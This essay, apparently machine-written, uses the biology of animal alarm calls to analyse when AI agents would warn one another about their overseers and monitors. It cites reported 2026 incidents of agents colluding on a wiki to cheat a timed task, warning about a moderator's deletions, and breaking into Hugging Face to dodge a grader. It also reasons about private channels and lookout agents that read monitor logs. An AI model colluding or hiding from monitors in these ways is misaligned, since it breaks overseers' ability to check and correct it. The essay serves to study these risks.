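# When AI agents would evolve warning signals against their overseers

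## What a warning against an overseer is, and when giving one pays

Many animals call out when they notice a predator, and others nearby take cover. In *The Evolution of Alarm Communication in Rodents*, Blumstein describes yellow-bellied marmots in a Colorado meadow chirping loudly as a golden eagle circled overhead, then running to their burrows. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an AI agent gave a similar warning in June 2026 on a German wiki that a swarm of agents was using to cheat on a timed task. It told the others that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and it named a backup page.

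Biologists have argued since the 1960s about why animals give alarm calls, because a call can draw the predator to the caller while benefiting others. A similar puzzle for AI agents is which incentives would lead a population of them to warn one another about the people and systems that check their work, and which arrangements would remove any benefit from doing so.

Here, an AI agent is a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop: the model plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and starts again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. When they write that an agent plans or colludes, they mean that its outputs look like those of a person who is planning or colluding, and they make no claim about understanding or intent. "Warn" needs the same caution, since we can study what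 a signal such as a marmot's chirp does without settling what the marmot has in mind.

### Signals, cues and the parties involved

Biologists use "signal" more narrowly than most people do. Scott-Phillips's definition, which appears in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, counts an act or structure as a signal if it affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response evolved too. A shove fails this test because it changes another animal's behaviour by force. A cue also fails, because others learn from it although nobody produced it to inform them. *The Indexical Voice* describes a cue as information "given off" and a signal as information "given". For example, the rustle of a foraging bird is a cue that gives its position away to a cat.

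The same behaviour in an AI agent can be either a cue or a signal. Suppose several agents trade messages on a shared board, and one stops posting whenever an auditor opens the logs. The others can learn from the silence, so it is a cue. If training then strengthens the silence because it kept the others out of trouble, it becomes a signal, even though the board looks the same. Current theory holds that many animal signals began as cues. In *From Cues to Signals*, Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) studied this process in a digital world of evolving predators and prey, and found that predators quickly evolved responses to cues from their prey. So listeners can evolve a response before any caller has gained from calling.

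A language model that learned English from human text can act on "the grader reads the logs" the first time it meets the sentence, without having evolved a response to that message. The strict biological definition of a signal requires an evolved response, so it would exclude such messages. Under a looser definition that includes them, a warning signal is a message or act that alerts others to a danger and persists because of its effect on them. The agent that gives the signal is the caller, and an agent that receives it is a listener.

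The overseer is the person or institution with authority over the agents, such as the company that trains them. A monitor is what the overseer uses to check on them, such as a reviewer, an automated grader or a stored log. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses "overseer agents" for separate AI components that watch the working agents, have no stake in their reward and step in when they detect suspicious coordination. Under the definitions here, those are monitors. Monitors can track what agents do (prices, bids, task outputs) or what they tell one another (messages, tool calls, notes saved to memory). A monitor that reads messages can catch the warning itself, but one that tracks only prices can detect at most the warning's effects.

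### Three messages that look alike

In a warning about an overseer, one agent alerts others to the danger that the overseer will catch them doing something. An agent can also warn others about a crashing server or an outside attacker. The caller, listeners and channel may be the same, but in these cases the overseer wants the listeners to avoid the danger and would gladly spend resources to have the warning sent. In reporting, an agent tells the overseer what other agents have done wrong.

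A message's wording often doesn't show which of these it is. "The log server restarts at noon" could help a colleague save its work or tell it when nothing will be recorded. If agents in an experiment share news of crashes, that shows they help one another, but it is weak evidence that they would help one another hide from an auditor.

A fairly clear example of a warning about a monitor comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents sometimes steered newcomers away from an answer that others had obtained illegitimately. The agents believed that an automated grader would search each agent's record for the answer and disqualify any agent that had seen it too early. The grader was the monitor, and OpenAI was the overseer. The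 wiki notice is a less clear example, because the moderator had authority over the wiki but not the agents. Still, the moderator was a person trying to stop them, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself classed the episode as misalignment, a failure to follow human intentions.

### How agents could come to warn

Agents could come to warn through selection during training, through reasoning within a single run, or through conventions that spread among agents while they run. Only the first closely resembles biological evolution.

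In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reid and colleagues credit much of agents' current skill to this kind of training. If attempts that contain warnings tend to score better, for whatever reason, warnings become more common even if nobody intends it. Behaviour varies between attempts, the score selects among the variants, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) pass the selected behaviour on to every later copy. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggested as an open question that something like this might explain how the agents found their wiki. Training could have written knowledge of the site into the model, so that new agents started out knowing where to look. This is a guess about how agents found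 a meeting place, not about warnings.

An agent can also arrive at a warning by reasoning within a run, even if no training update ever rewarded one. It reads its instructions, notices that other agents face the same grader, and writes them a note. The reasoning that METR quotes from the Hugging Face incident reads as if the agents worked it out on the spot. One agent, on finding the message board, wrote "We've found other agents!" Another, which later sent out hundreds of assignments, reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts". OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, so nobody had instructed them to organise. But we can't rule out from the quotations that earlier training had rewarded similar teamwork, so a warning that looks newly reasoned may still be partly a result of past rewards.

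Conventions spread by copying, and the wiki is an unusually good source of data on this because it records what each agent could see before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) followed agents that lasted about an hour each and remembered nothing afterwards, though newcomers could read the pages earlier agents had left. An agent chose a page, a name and a wording with a probability close to each option's share of what it could see. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers took a name containing "Scout". A model reproduced the spread of names by assuming that newcomers copy pieces of recent names and invent a new piece 7% of the time, with no piece better than any other. The same model describes the turnover of human first names. This route therefore resembles cultural evolution,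 and it doesn't change any AI model's weights.

A warning could probably spread by copying even if it helped nobody. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared human players with several kinds of artificial agent in a search game. Language-model agents copied more than any other class, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it did was only 0.25 for them, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two agents built on standard search algorithms. METR also found shared rules on the Hugging Face board, with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP.

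De Marzo and colleagues measured names and wording, so the step to warnings is an extrapolation. Their method does suggest how to tell a copied warning from one that agents bring with them. Where two forms compete for the same job, they model the chance that an agent writes form A as

a + (1 − a − b) × s

where s is the share of form A on the page, a is the chance of writing A when the page shows only its rival, and b is the chance of writing the rival when the page shows only A. The two floors, a and b, capture what an agent writes regardless of what it sees. Together they averaged 0.28 for typographic habits, which the model already had, and 0.09 for terms that agents had coined on the wiki. Applied to warnings, a high floor would point to training or fresh reasoning. A floor near zero would point to copying, and wiping the page should then end the warnings.

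The routes can also combine. For example, one agent might work out a warning by reasoning, and others might copy it. If their runs are used in training and score well, the warning becomes part of the model's weights.

### The calling condition

When would giving a warning pay? Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, is the usual starting point: a costly act of help spreads when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Relatedness is the chance, above the population average, that two individuals share a given gene. The calling condition below is bookkeeping built on that rule, meant for comparing arguments, and it is not an empirical finding. A warning pays when

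**w × n × q × L + d > c**

- w is the weight on others: how much a listener's gain counts in whatever selects or rewards the caller's behaviour. Among animals it is relatedness.
- n is the number of listeners.
- q is how far the warning lowers each listener's chance of getting caught.
- L is what a listener loses if the overseer catches it.
- d is the direct benefit, a gain from warning that comes back to the caller itself.
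- c is what the warning costs the caller.

L, d and c need a common currency, which would be surviving offspring for a squirrel and reward for an agent in training.

Suppose ten agents hear a warning (n = 10) that lowers each one's chance of getting caught by 20 percentage points (q = 0.2), and an agent that gets caught loses 5 units (L = 5). Each listener gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit on average, so together they gain 10. The caller loses 3 units by giving the warning (c = 3) and gets nothing back (d = 0). The condition becomes 10w > 3, so the warning is worth giving only if w exceeds 0.3. In an animal population, a caller surrounded by full siblings (relatedness 0.5) would meet this condition, but one surrounded by half-siblings (0.25) would not.

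The result depends heavily on the number of listeners. With a hundred listeners, w need only exceed 0.03. If there are only two, they gain 2 units in total, which is less than the caller loses, so even a caller whose reward counted their gains in full would do better to keep quiet.

Blumstein lists three components of c for animals: energy, time lost from other activities, and the risk of drawing the predator. The energy is probably trivial for a single short call, as it is for an agent writing one more sentence. Lost time varies more. The wiki agents had as little as about a minute for some answers, but in one example they waited more than forty minutes between questions, when posting a notice would have taken almost no time from other work. The danger to the caller is the hardest to measure in the field. Blumstein knew of only one study that had compared the fates of callers and non-callers.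 In that study, of Belding's ground squirrels, callers died more often when the predator came on foot. For an AI agent, the equivalent danger is that the overseer reads the message and penalises its author.

Two features of the AI case have no good parallel in a marmot colony. First, an agent can choose not to misbehave, whereas a marmot can't choose not to be prey. If the monitor is accurate, q is zero for an agent that behaves well, so that agent isn't counted among the listeners who gain. Second, unlike an eagle, which doesn't control how closely related the marmots are, the overseer sets many of these numbers by deciding what to check, what to penalise and who shares in a reward.

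Selection depends on what actually happens, but an agent reasoning within a run can only use what it believes. In the Hugging Face case, METR's understanding is that OpenAI never built the check the agents feared. If so, the true q was zero and the agents' warnings didn't protect newcomers from anything, so training on the actual scores would not have favoured those warnings.

Much of the disagreement about where warnings come from is about which term matters most. The view that agents will warn those that share their genes or weights treats w as the most important. In the worked case, giving a warning is then favoured only if w is above 0.3. Copies of one model share all their weights, but this makes w equal to 1 only if the training process credits a caller's behaviour with what its listeners gain.

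Others emphasize d. If an agent itself gains more than 3 units by warning, it benefits overall even at w = 0, so it would warn total strangers.

A third view is that the answer depends on whether the overseer can hear the warning, mainly because this affects c, what the caller stands to lose. On a private channel, c might fall from 3 to 0.5, and then any w above 0.05 is enough. If the overseer reads everything and c is 12, no w up to 1 is enough, because the listeners' total gain is only 10.

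The remaining view stresses none of the terms because it holds that a model that has read human accounts of lookouts and tip-offs can produce a warning the first time the situation calls for one, without any selection. The calling condition then has no bearing on how the warning began, but it may still affect whether the warning lasts. An agent that warns during training gets a score for that attempt like any other, and the next update will strengthen or weaken the habit accordingly.

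## First view: agents will warn those that share their genes or weights

A habit of warning others can spread even when it harms the caller, as long as enough of the listeners carry the same habit. This is kin selection, in which a behaviour spreads because it helps relatives that carry the same genes. The argument can also apply to AI agents, since copies of one model are more alike than any two siblings.

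### From Maynard Smith's puzzle to Hamilton's rule

Blumstein (2007), in *The Evolution, Function, and Meaning of Marmot Alarm Communication*, traces the puzzle of why animals make risky alarm calls to a 1965 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith, *The Evolution of Alarm Calls*. A silent animal can take cover when its neighbours call, without the risk of calling. If the tendency to call is inherited, silent animals should leave more offspring on average, and calling should die out. According to Bergstrom and Lachmann (2001), in *Alarm calls as costly signals of antipredator vigilance*, biologists have typically explained alarm calls by kin selection (calling helps relatives, who share the caller's genes), by the chance that others will return the favour, or by both.

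*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) supplied the mathematics for kin selection. In a simplified version, suppose a fraction p of the population has a gene that makes its carriers call. Each call leaves the caller with c fewer offspring and gives one listener b extra offspring. Assume also that each offspring carries the same version of the gene as its parent.

The caller's lost offspring would all have carried the gene, compared with a fraction p of the population at large. Losing them lowers the gene's share in proportion to c × (1 − p). The listener has the gene with probability r + (1 − r) × p, where r is relatedness: it either shares the caller's gene through a common ancestor or has it at the ordinary rate. Its extra offspring therefore carry the gene more often than average by r × (1 − p), which raises the gene's share in proportion to b × r × (1 − p).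 The net change is proportional to

(1 − p) × (r × b − c)

so calling spreads when **r × b > c**, which is Hamilton's rule. It makes no difference to the condition whether the gene is rare or common. Helping a stranger does nothing for the gene, because strangers carry it at the ordinary rate.

Several animals usually hear a call. The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* describes how Hamilton added up the benefits to all the relatives that hear a bird's call, each weighted by relatedness. Suppose a call raises the caller's own risk of death by 2 percentage points and lowers each listener's by 3, and that every animal would have the same number of future offspring if it survived. The listeners are a daughter (r = 1/2), a half-sister (1/4), a granddaughter (1/4) and five strangers (0). Their relatedness adds up to 1, so the weighted benefit is 3 points, which exceeds the caller's added risk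 of 2, and selection favors calling. If the daughter moves away, the total relatedness drops to 1/2 and the weighted benefit to 1.5 points, so selection favors keeping quiet.

The strangers benefit from the call as much as anyone, but they don't affect whether the calling condition is met. In that condition, w is the average relatedness of the audience, which is 1/8 across the eight listeners here. Adding strangers raises n and lowers w, so their product stays the same.

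Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, thought that warnings could meet this condition fairly easily, because the risk to the caller is probably small. He found this plausible even without counting parents that warn their young. For example, he guessed that the average relatedness in a rabbit warren was enough to explain why rabbits thump the ground.

### Sherman's ground squirrels

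Sherman (1977), in *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls*, tested the idea in the field. From 1974 to 1976, Sherman and assistants watched Belding's ground squirrels in Tioga Pass Meadow, in California's Sierra Nevada. Researchers had been marking the animals there since 1969, so Sherman knew their ages and could trace kinship through mothers, though not through fathers. Hair dye made individuals recognisable from a distance. Observers could pick out the caller even in a cluster, because a calling squirrel opens its mouth and its chest visibly shakes.

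In 3,082 hours of observation, the team saw marked squirrels and a predatory mammal together 102 times. Of these encounters, 67 involved long-tailed weasels, and the rest involved badgers, dogs, coyotes and pine martens. The predators killed nine squirrels.

The test is possible because female squirrels usually have relatives within earshot and adult males usually don't. Daughters settle near their birthplace, while sons leave. At two years old, females had burrows an average of 47 metres from where they were born, compared with 450 metres for males. The males that had mated most also moved away at about the time their young were born.

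Females called more often than expected from their numbers, and males less often. At least one animal called in 40 of 47 encounters (85%) when only females were present, compared with 4 of 22 (18%) when only males were. This fits kin selection, but also any other explanation in which females call more, so Sherman compared females with one another. The table gives the results for breeding females. The expected numbers, in brackets, come from dividing the calls in each row among the groups according to how often each was present.

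| Group | Calls, out of times present | Compared with | Calls, out of times present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter or granddaughter alive, no other known relatives | 18 of 27 (12) | No known living relatives | 5 of 24 (11) |
| Mother or sister alive, no descendants | 13 of 18 (8) | No known living relatives | 3 of 17 (8) |
| Resident in the area in an earlier year | 64 of 168 (56) | Temporary visitor | 9 of 49 (17) |
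| Relative alive and present | 9 of 21 (9) | Relative alive but not present | 6 of 11 (6) |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. I'd expect the difference in the first row even if calling were only a form of maternal care, so the second row is more informative.

Females with a living mother or sister but no descendants called far more often than females with no known relatives.

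The samples are small, and the figures for breeding females without relatives vary widely. They called in about a fifth of encounters in the first two rows, but 14 times out of 19 in a further comparison with females that weren't breeding. Sherman doesn't explain the difference. The comparisons may draw on different encounters, so it is safer to compare numbers within a row than to treat them as general rates of calling.

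Sherman also checked other explanations. If calls diverted the predator to other prey, they should have caused panic or bunching, but they didn't, and callers often sat upright on prominent rocks and looked straight at the predator. If calls discouraged pursuit, predators should have turned away from callers, but all five species stalked or chased them. Callers might also gain by preventing a kill that would bring the predator back, but predators returned no sooner to places where they had killed than to places where they hadn't. Females with living relatives called just as readily when known non-callers were around, which is weak evidence against an exchange of favours. Sherman couldn't separate kin selection from a benefit to the group as a whole, because the groups were families.

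Calling seems to have been risky. Predators stalked or chased 14 of 107 callers (13%) and 8 of 168 non-callers (5%). This is a correlation, and callers might already have been in more exposed positions. They weren't simply the squirrels nearest the predator, though. When a breeding female was nearest, she called first in only 9 of 32 cases.

Applied to alarm calls, Hamilton's rule depends on relatedness, the harm to the caller and the benefit to the listener. Sherman had good information on relatedness and some on harm, but he didn't measure how much a call improved a listener's chance of survival. His study therefore confirms a prediction about who calls, but it doesn't show that the benefits to listeners, weighted by relatedness, exceeded the harm to the caller.

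### Rules of thumb

The last row of the table suggests that females don't check which relatives are listening. Those with a living relative called about as often when it was absent as when it was present, though the numbers are very small. Hamilton had anticipated something like this. An animal doesn't need to work out its relatedness to each neighbour if a simpler cue is usually right. It might be enough to be more generous near home than elsewhere.

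Macmillan's *Apparent altruism toward relatives can evolve through kin selection*, a textbook section, describes a more direct test. Researchers moved adult female Belding's ground squirrels to distant colonies where they had no close relatives, and the females reportedly called as readily among strangers as at home. The textbook concludes that older females follow a simple rule of acting as though they had plenty of kin nearby.

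This report needs caution because the textbook cites no study for it. The textbook also states that predators kill the caller about half the time, which is far from Sherman's figures. (Three of the six adults killed in Sherman's study had just called, but that is a proportion of the animals killed, not of the callers.) Sherman's temporary visitors are also evidence against the report, since they called only about half as often as expected. Their visits lasted less than an hour, so they aren't equivalent to transplanted animals, but their behaviour fits a rule tied to home better than one tied to age and sex.

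Selection acts on the average result of a behaviour in the conditions where it evolved. If those conditions change, an animal that follows either rule of thumb can therefore warn strangers at a loss to itself, and seeing this wouldn't refute kin selection.

Animals can also recognise relatives without helping them. Milius reports in *Science News* that Jill Mateo found Belding's ground squirrels can detect distant relatives by smell but still treat them as outsiders.

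### Evidence from other rodents

Yellow-bellied marmots are harder for this view to explain. In *Alarm calling in yellow-bellied marmots* (1997), Blumstein, Steinmetz and colleagues studied six social groups in Colorado whose family trees they knew. Natural alarms were rare, so the researchers provoked more by walking towards the marmots, bringing dogs, flying a model glider painted like an eagle and driving a stuffed badger on a radio-controlled chassis. They identified the caller 148 times.

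The researchers added up each marmot's relatedness to every other member of its group. If calling depends on how many shared genes the marmots within earshot carry, marmots with higher totals should call more, but the total explained no significant variation in calling rates. Whether a female had her own pups above ground that year explained 42% of the variation. Mothers' calling rate rose from 0.05 calls an hour before their pups emerged to 0.31 afterwards, while the rate for other adult females fell from 0.08 to 0.04. This sample included only four mothers, but older records that included 20 mothers showed a similar rise.

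This result is compatible with kin selection, because a pup has half its mother's genes, so warning it can satisfy Hamilton's rule as well as warning a sister can. Pups probably also gain more from a warning than adults do, which the summed relatedness leaves out. But the result does undermine the idea that you can predict calling by counting relatives. It is stronger evidence because calling looked low-risk. The marmots gave 135 of 141 calls within five metres of a burrow, about two seconds from safety, so even a modest benefit to sisters or nieces should have been enough to favour calling. However, the main analysis covered 25 animals and could easily have missed a small effect.

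Blumstein later suggested that the two species differ because of where they live. Ground squirrels occupy denser meadows, where many kinds of relative can hear a call. Marmots live in scattered patches, mostly among their own offspring and those of female relatives.

These studies concern why animals give alarm calls now, which may differ from why calling first evolved. *The evolution of vocal alarm communication in rodents* (Shelley and Blumstein, 2004) examined the origins of calling by comparing 209 species on whether they call, are active by day and live socially. It used social living as a sign that relatives are likely to be nearby. Calling occurs in 111 of the 129 species active by day (86%) and 25 of the 80 nocturnal ones (31%). The difference between social and non-social species is smaller, with 78% and 47% calling. Activity by day accounted for about three times as much of the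 variation in calling as social living did.

They then used the rodent family tree to estimate which trait came first. Daytime activity preceded calling under both reconstruction methods. The evidence that social living preceded calling was marginal under one method and absent under the other. Shelley and Blumstein infer that calls may have started as messages to predators, which an animal can send more safely when it can see what the predator is doing. On this account, benefits to relatives help maintain calling in some species but did not start it.

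They acknowledge another possibility, that calls began as warnings to offspring but could evolve only once daylight made calling safe enough. Their reply is that all species have vulnerable young, so virtually all day-active species should then call. I don't think

 this reply settles much, since 86% of them do. Social living is also a rough stand-in for relatedness, because a mother of a "non-social" species still has her young around her for a time.

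Even when callers live near relatives, it can be hard to show that relatedness explains their calling. Harris's antelope squirrels live alone in overlapping ranges in the Arizona desert, and earlier observations found that more of the callers were female. In *Female philopatry may influence antipredatory behavior in a solitary mammal*, Burnett, Hein and colleagues (2025) sampled DNA from 47 squirrels to see whether neighbouring females were related. Genetic distance increased with geographic distance among females (a correlation of 0.29) but hardly at all among males (0.03), as it would if daughters stay near home and sons leave. The researchers conclude that kin selection may partly explain why females call more.

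The evidence supports little more than "partly". Average relatedness between females was only 0.021, so for kin selection to favour it, a call would have to benefit its listeners about 48 times as much as it harmed the caller. Close neighbours can be much more closely related, but some aren't related at all. Burnett and colleagues also saw no clear response to neighbours' calls in two years of fieldwork, and some calls were too quiet for a neighbour to hear. They think the squirrels probably direct their calls at the predator.

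They also mention the round-tailed ground squirrel, which gives alarm calls although it lives in groups of unrelated animals. Blumstein's review, however, lists the same species among the early evidence that callers warn their kin. The two sources may describe different populations, but the case shows why it matters to measure relatedness instead of assuming it from how a species lives.

The animal evidence supports kin selection as one reason some species keep calling, most clearly when the listeners are the caller's own young. The best evidence here that it extends to other relatives comes from the females in Sherman's study that had mothers or sisters but no descendants.

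### Copies of one model as a clone

Because copies of one AI model share all their weights, someone who applies kin selection to them would treat them as a clone, a set of genetically identical organisms, and set relatedness to 1. Kin selection would then favor any warning that gives listeners more in total than the caller loses. In the earlier case, where ten listeners gain a total of 10 units and the caller loses 3, the clone gains 7 units overall. The audience may also include few unrelated listeners, since a company can run thousands of copies of the same model on one task.

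In 1964, Hamilton noted that his theory predicts "the highest degree of mutual altruism" among members of a clone. The cells of a body fit this prediction well. So do the 10,000 or so cells in a colony of *Volvox*, a green alga, which all come from a single cell through about 14 rounds of division. But clonal organisms that live separately seem to compete with each other almost as much as sexual organisms do, and any altruism among them is hard to detect.

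Hamilton's explanation was partly that such populations are less uniform than they look, because many of them occasionally reproduce sexually. Mutation also makes the members of a clone less alike, but this takes tens of thousands of generations. A new selfish mutation can spread much sooner. No other member of the clone carries it yet, so its bearer is effectively unrelated to them at that gene and gains by exploiting them.

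None of these explanations applies to copies of a finished model. Their weights stay fixed while they run, so a selfish variant can't arise in one copy and spread unless someone retrains it. In this respect, AI models fit the comparison with a clone better than bacteria do.

The view seems to predict that agents would warn copies of their own model more readily than they would warn agents built on another model. But the ground squirrels suggest that if every agent on a message board during training is a copy, a model could learn to warn whoever is on the board. It might then go on doing so after release, when some of the other agents are built on different models. A fair test would therefore have to vary the mix of agents on the board both during training and after release.

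The first objection to this view is that shared weights do not guarantee a shared reward. A ground squirrel saved by its sister's call can pass on any gene for calling that it carries, even if it never calls itself. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent step. When an agent heeds a warning and scores well, the update strengthens heeding, because that is what the agent did in its own attempt. The caller acted in a different attempt, which has its own score. If that score doesn't include what the listeners gained, w is 0 even though the two agents are identical, and the caller in the ten-listener case is 3 units worse off.

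Some of the benefit might still affect the caller's behaviour indirectly, because the same weights produce both calling and heeding. An update that makes a model more willing to act on messages could also make it more willing to send them. But that would be a side effect of how the model generalises, and relatedness doesn't predict its size or even its direction.

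## Second view: agents will warn when the warning pays the caller

The direct benefit to the caller (d) can also make a warning worthwhile, whether the listeners are siblings, strangers or another species. This view predicts that an AI agent would warn agents built by a rival developer as readily as copies of itself, if it would lose something when they got caught.

### How a call can repay the caller

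Sometimes a caller warns others because it benefits from keeping them alive. A bird that loses its mate may also lose its next brood, so warning the mate protects the caller's own chance to breed. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Web Topics* uses the term pseudo-reciprocity for cases in which one animal helps another and then benefits from the other's gain, without the two ever swapping roles. Other group members can also benefit the caller by finding food or keeping watch.

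Callers may also manipulate their listeners, an idea that goes back to Charnov and Krebs (1975), in *The evolution of alarm calls*. *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies* (Kuspiel, Bebbington and Kingma, 2026) describes how this could work. A call makes the others flee, and their movement may confuse the predator, distract it from the caller or spread the risk over more animals. An AI agent could similarly tell others to delete their notes immediately, so that a reviewer would have a dozen deletions to look into instead of only the caller's. The evidence from animals is weak, though, and Sherman found no sign of such manipulation in ground squirrels. If responding regularly harmed listeners, they should also evolve to ignore the call.

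Callers might instead get their reward later. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers modelled animals that help one another in turn and showed how selection can work against cheats that accept help without returning it. One of his three examples was warning cries in birds.

Blumstein gives good reason to doubt that this explains alarm calls. A loud call benefits everyone within earshot, including cheats, and the caller can't choose who hears it. Belding's ground squirrels can remember individuals by smell for at least nine months, so memory isn't the obstacle. But Blumstein found no evidence that callers of any rodent species take turns, or that they stop calling when their neighbours are unreliable.

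Repayment is more plausible when an animal can direct its help at one partner. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues with pied flycatchers, which attack owls near their nests. Each of 32 pairs could help a pair that had earlier helped it or a pair that hadn't. Thirty attacked the owl near the pair that had helped, two stayed at their own nest, and none went to the other pair. But *The reciprocity controversy* (Carter, 2014) notes that researchers have disputed every claimed case, including this one. Most reviews now conclude that reciprocity is absent or very rare outside humans.

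An AI agent can send a message to a single recipient, so Blumstein's objection applies less to AI. The bigger problem is that agents as short-lived as those on the German wiki have little chance of seeing a favour returned.

### Sentinels that guard for their own sake

Meerkats spend hours digging for food and can't see predators while they dig. About half the time, one member of the group climbs to a raised spot and keeps watch. Clutton-Brock and colleagues argued in *Selfish sentinels in cooperative mammals* (1999) that keeping watch mostly isn't a sacrifice, even though the sentinel isn't eating.

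*Guarding Behavior in Meerkats* (Short, 2021) presents the researchers' evidence as a teaching case. In six groups, they gave some helpers (adults that don't normally breed) 25 grams of hard-boiled egg a day for 30 days. The fed helpers guarded more than unfed helpers in the same groups, as you'd expect if animals guard once they are full and have little to gain from more foraging. Guards also used safe sites. In more than 2,000 hours of observation, no predator attacked a raised guard, probably because guards usually saw the predator first. Meerkats living alone spent as much time on raised guard as those in groups, although they had only themselves to protect.

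This explains why meerkats keep watch better than it explains why they call, since a meerkat watching for its own safety could slip silently into a hole. But a meerkat with a full stomach and cover nearby risks little by calling, so even a small benefit from its companions' survival might be enough to favor calling.

A later study suggests meerkats don't guard only for themselves. The University of Cambridge's *Research suggests meerkat predator-scanning behaviour is altruistic* describes how Peter Santema and colleagues watched helpers just before and after the dominant female's pups joined the group on foraging trips. The helpers became more vigilant as soon as the pups arrived. Self-protection doesn't easily explain this increase, though it can explain why helpers guard when no pups are around.

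Arabian babblers, which are desert birds, provide more direct evidence about calling. *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters* reports that birds that had left their groups and lived alone still acted as sentinels and gave alarm calls at the same rate as before. They had no companions to warn, so the calls must have benefited the callers in some other way, perhaps by showing predators that they had been seen.

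Selfish groups can also have a dedicated lookout, so having one doesn't show that a group is cooperating. In *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026) modelled the trade-off between detecting predators and what animals give up to keep watch. In an open field, each extra minute of watching reduces foraging by more than the last, so every member watches a little. Where most of the effort goes into reaching a vantage point, and watching from it takes little more, one or a few members do nearly all the watching. Both patterns appear whether members serve themselves or the group. AI agents may often be in the vantage-point situation, because an agent that has found a way to read a monitor's logs can check them again with almost no effort.

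A lookout role may not survive training, however. In Pilgrim and colleagues' 2025 preprint, sentinel groups are stable when members keep adjusting to one another, but mutants that watch less can always invade a population of sentinels. The researchers think the first analysis suits animals better, because animals adjust their vigilance from moment to moment. An AI agent's reasoning within a run resembles this adjustment, so agents might appoint a lookout during a run. Training on individual scores resembles selection among mutants, so later training might gradually remove the habit. The researchers also assume that any animal that spots a predator will warn the rest, so their model doesn't explain why it would.

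### The magpie experiment

Kuspiel and colleagues tested several of these explanations at once. Eurasian magpies suit this test because some live alone, some gather in loose flocks, and some live in pairs that hold a territory all year. The researchers uncovered a stuffed animal in view of wild magpies in and around five Dutch towns and recorded the birds for ten minutes. The animal was a fox or polecat on the ground, a sparrowhawk on a pole, or a harmless pigeon. They analysed 131 of the 141 trials: 36 with single magpies, 60 with pairs or families, and 35 with flocks.

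Pairs and families called significantly more than single magpies or flocks, even after the researchers allowed for the number of birds present. They also came closer to the ground predators than to the pigeon, whereas flocks kept further from the predators. The table compares these results with what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation for calling | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It tells the predator that the caller has seen it | Single magpies call at predators | They rarely called at anything |
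| It makes others flee or attack, which protects the caller | Flocks flee or mob together | No obvious joint flight or intense mobbing |
| It keeps useful flock members alive | Flocks call strongly at predators | Flocks called little |
| It warns relatives other than offspring | Flocks that contain relatives call strongly | Flocks called little, but their kinship is unknown |
| It impresses possible mates | Flock members take risks near predators | They kept their distance |
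| It protects a mate or offspring | Pairs and families respond most | They did |

The results most clearly weigh against the idea that calls serve the caller's own immediate safety. They are weaker evidence about kin selection, because nobody knows whether the flocks contained relatives.

The last row combines protecting offspring with protecting a mate, which the calling condition treats separately. Protecting offspring counts under w, so the first view already covers it. A mate is usually unrelated to the caller, so protecting it counts under d. The experiment therefore supports the second view only if magpies also call to protect their mates.

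In summer, pairs with no fledglings in sight responded about as strongly as families did, but they may have had chicks in the nest. Autumn is a cleaner comparison because the young have left by then. Kuspiel and colleagues conclude that magpies protect their partners outside the breeding season too. They base this on how closely the birds approached, which didn't differ significantly between seasons, and on intense calling by some pairs. However, in the 21 autumn trials, pairs called no more at ground predators than at the pigeon (P = 0.88), so this is fairly weak evidence that magpies call to save a mate when no young are at stake.

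The summer result also has limits. The gap in calling between pairs and other magpies didn't depend significantly on which model the birds saw, so paired magpies may chatter more regardless of what they see. The people who counted the calls knew which model each recording involved. The magpies hardly reacted to the sparrowhawk, so it's unclear how they warn one another about attacks from the air.

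### Treehoppers and their ant guards

A caller can also benefit from alerting another species. The treehopper *Publilia concava* is a small insect that excretes a sugary liquid called honeydew. Ants collect the honeydew and protect the treehoppers from predators such as ladybeetles, which eat young treehoppers.

In *Acoustic alarm signalling facilitates predator protection of treehoppers by mutualist ant bodyguards*, Morales, Barone and Henry (2008) put hungry ladybeetles on plants that each held a female treehopper and her brood. Across ten encounters, the females produced about four times as many vibrations after touching a beetle as before. Contact with ants caused no such increase.

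The researchers then played a recorded alarm through plants in the field, in trials that lasted up to ten minutes. The odds that ants found a ladybeetle during the alarm were 2.7 times as high as with silence and 2.9 times as high as with a courtship signal. More ants were also patrolling at the end of the alarm trials. These trials all used the same recording, so other treehoppers' alarms might be more or less effective.

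Relatedness can't explain why a treehopper signals to ants. The caller benefits from the ants' help, although much of that benefit is protection for her offspring. Rewarding the ants with honeydew also takes little extra effort, because treehoppers would excrete it as waste anyway. In an AI parallel, an agent that can't edit a log would alert another agent that can edit it and that depends on the first agent's work.

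### When one call is enough

When several animals notice the same predator, each would do best if another took the risk of calling. This is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Archetti applied it to alarm calls in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009).

Suppose N players notice a danger, and each decides whether to call without knowing what the others will do. One call saves everyone, but each player that calls loses c. If nobody calls, every player loses L, which is larger than c.

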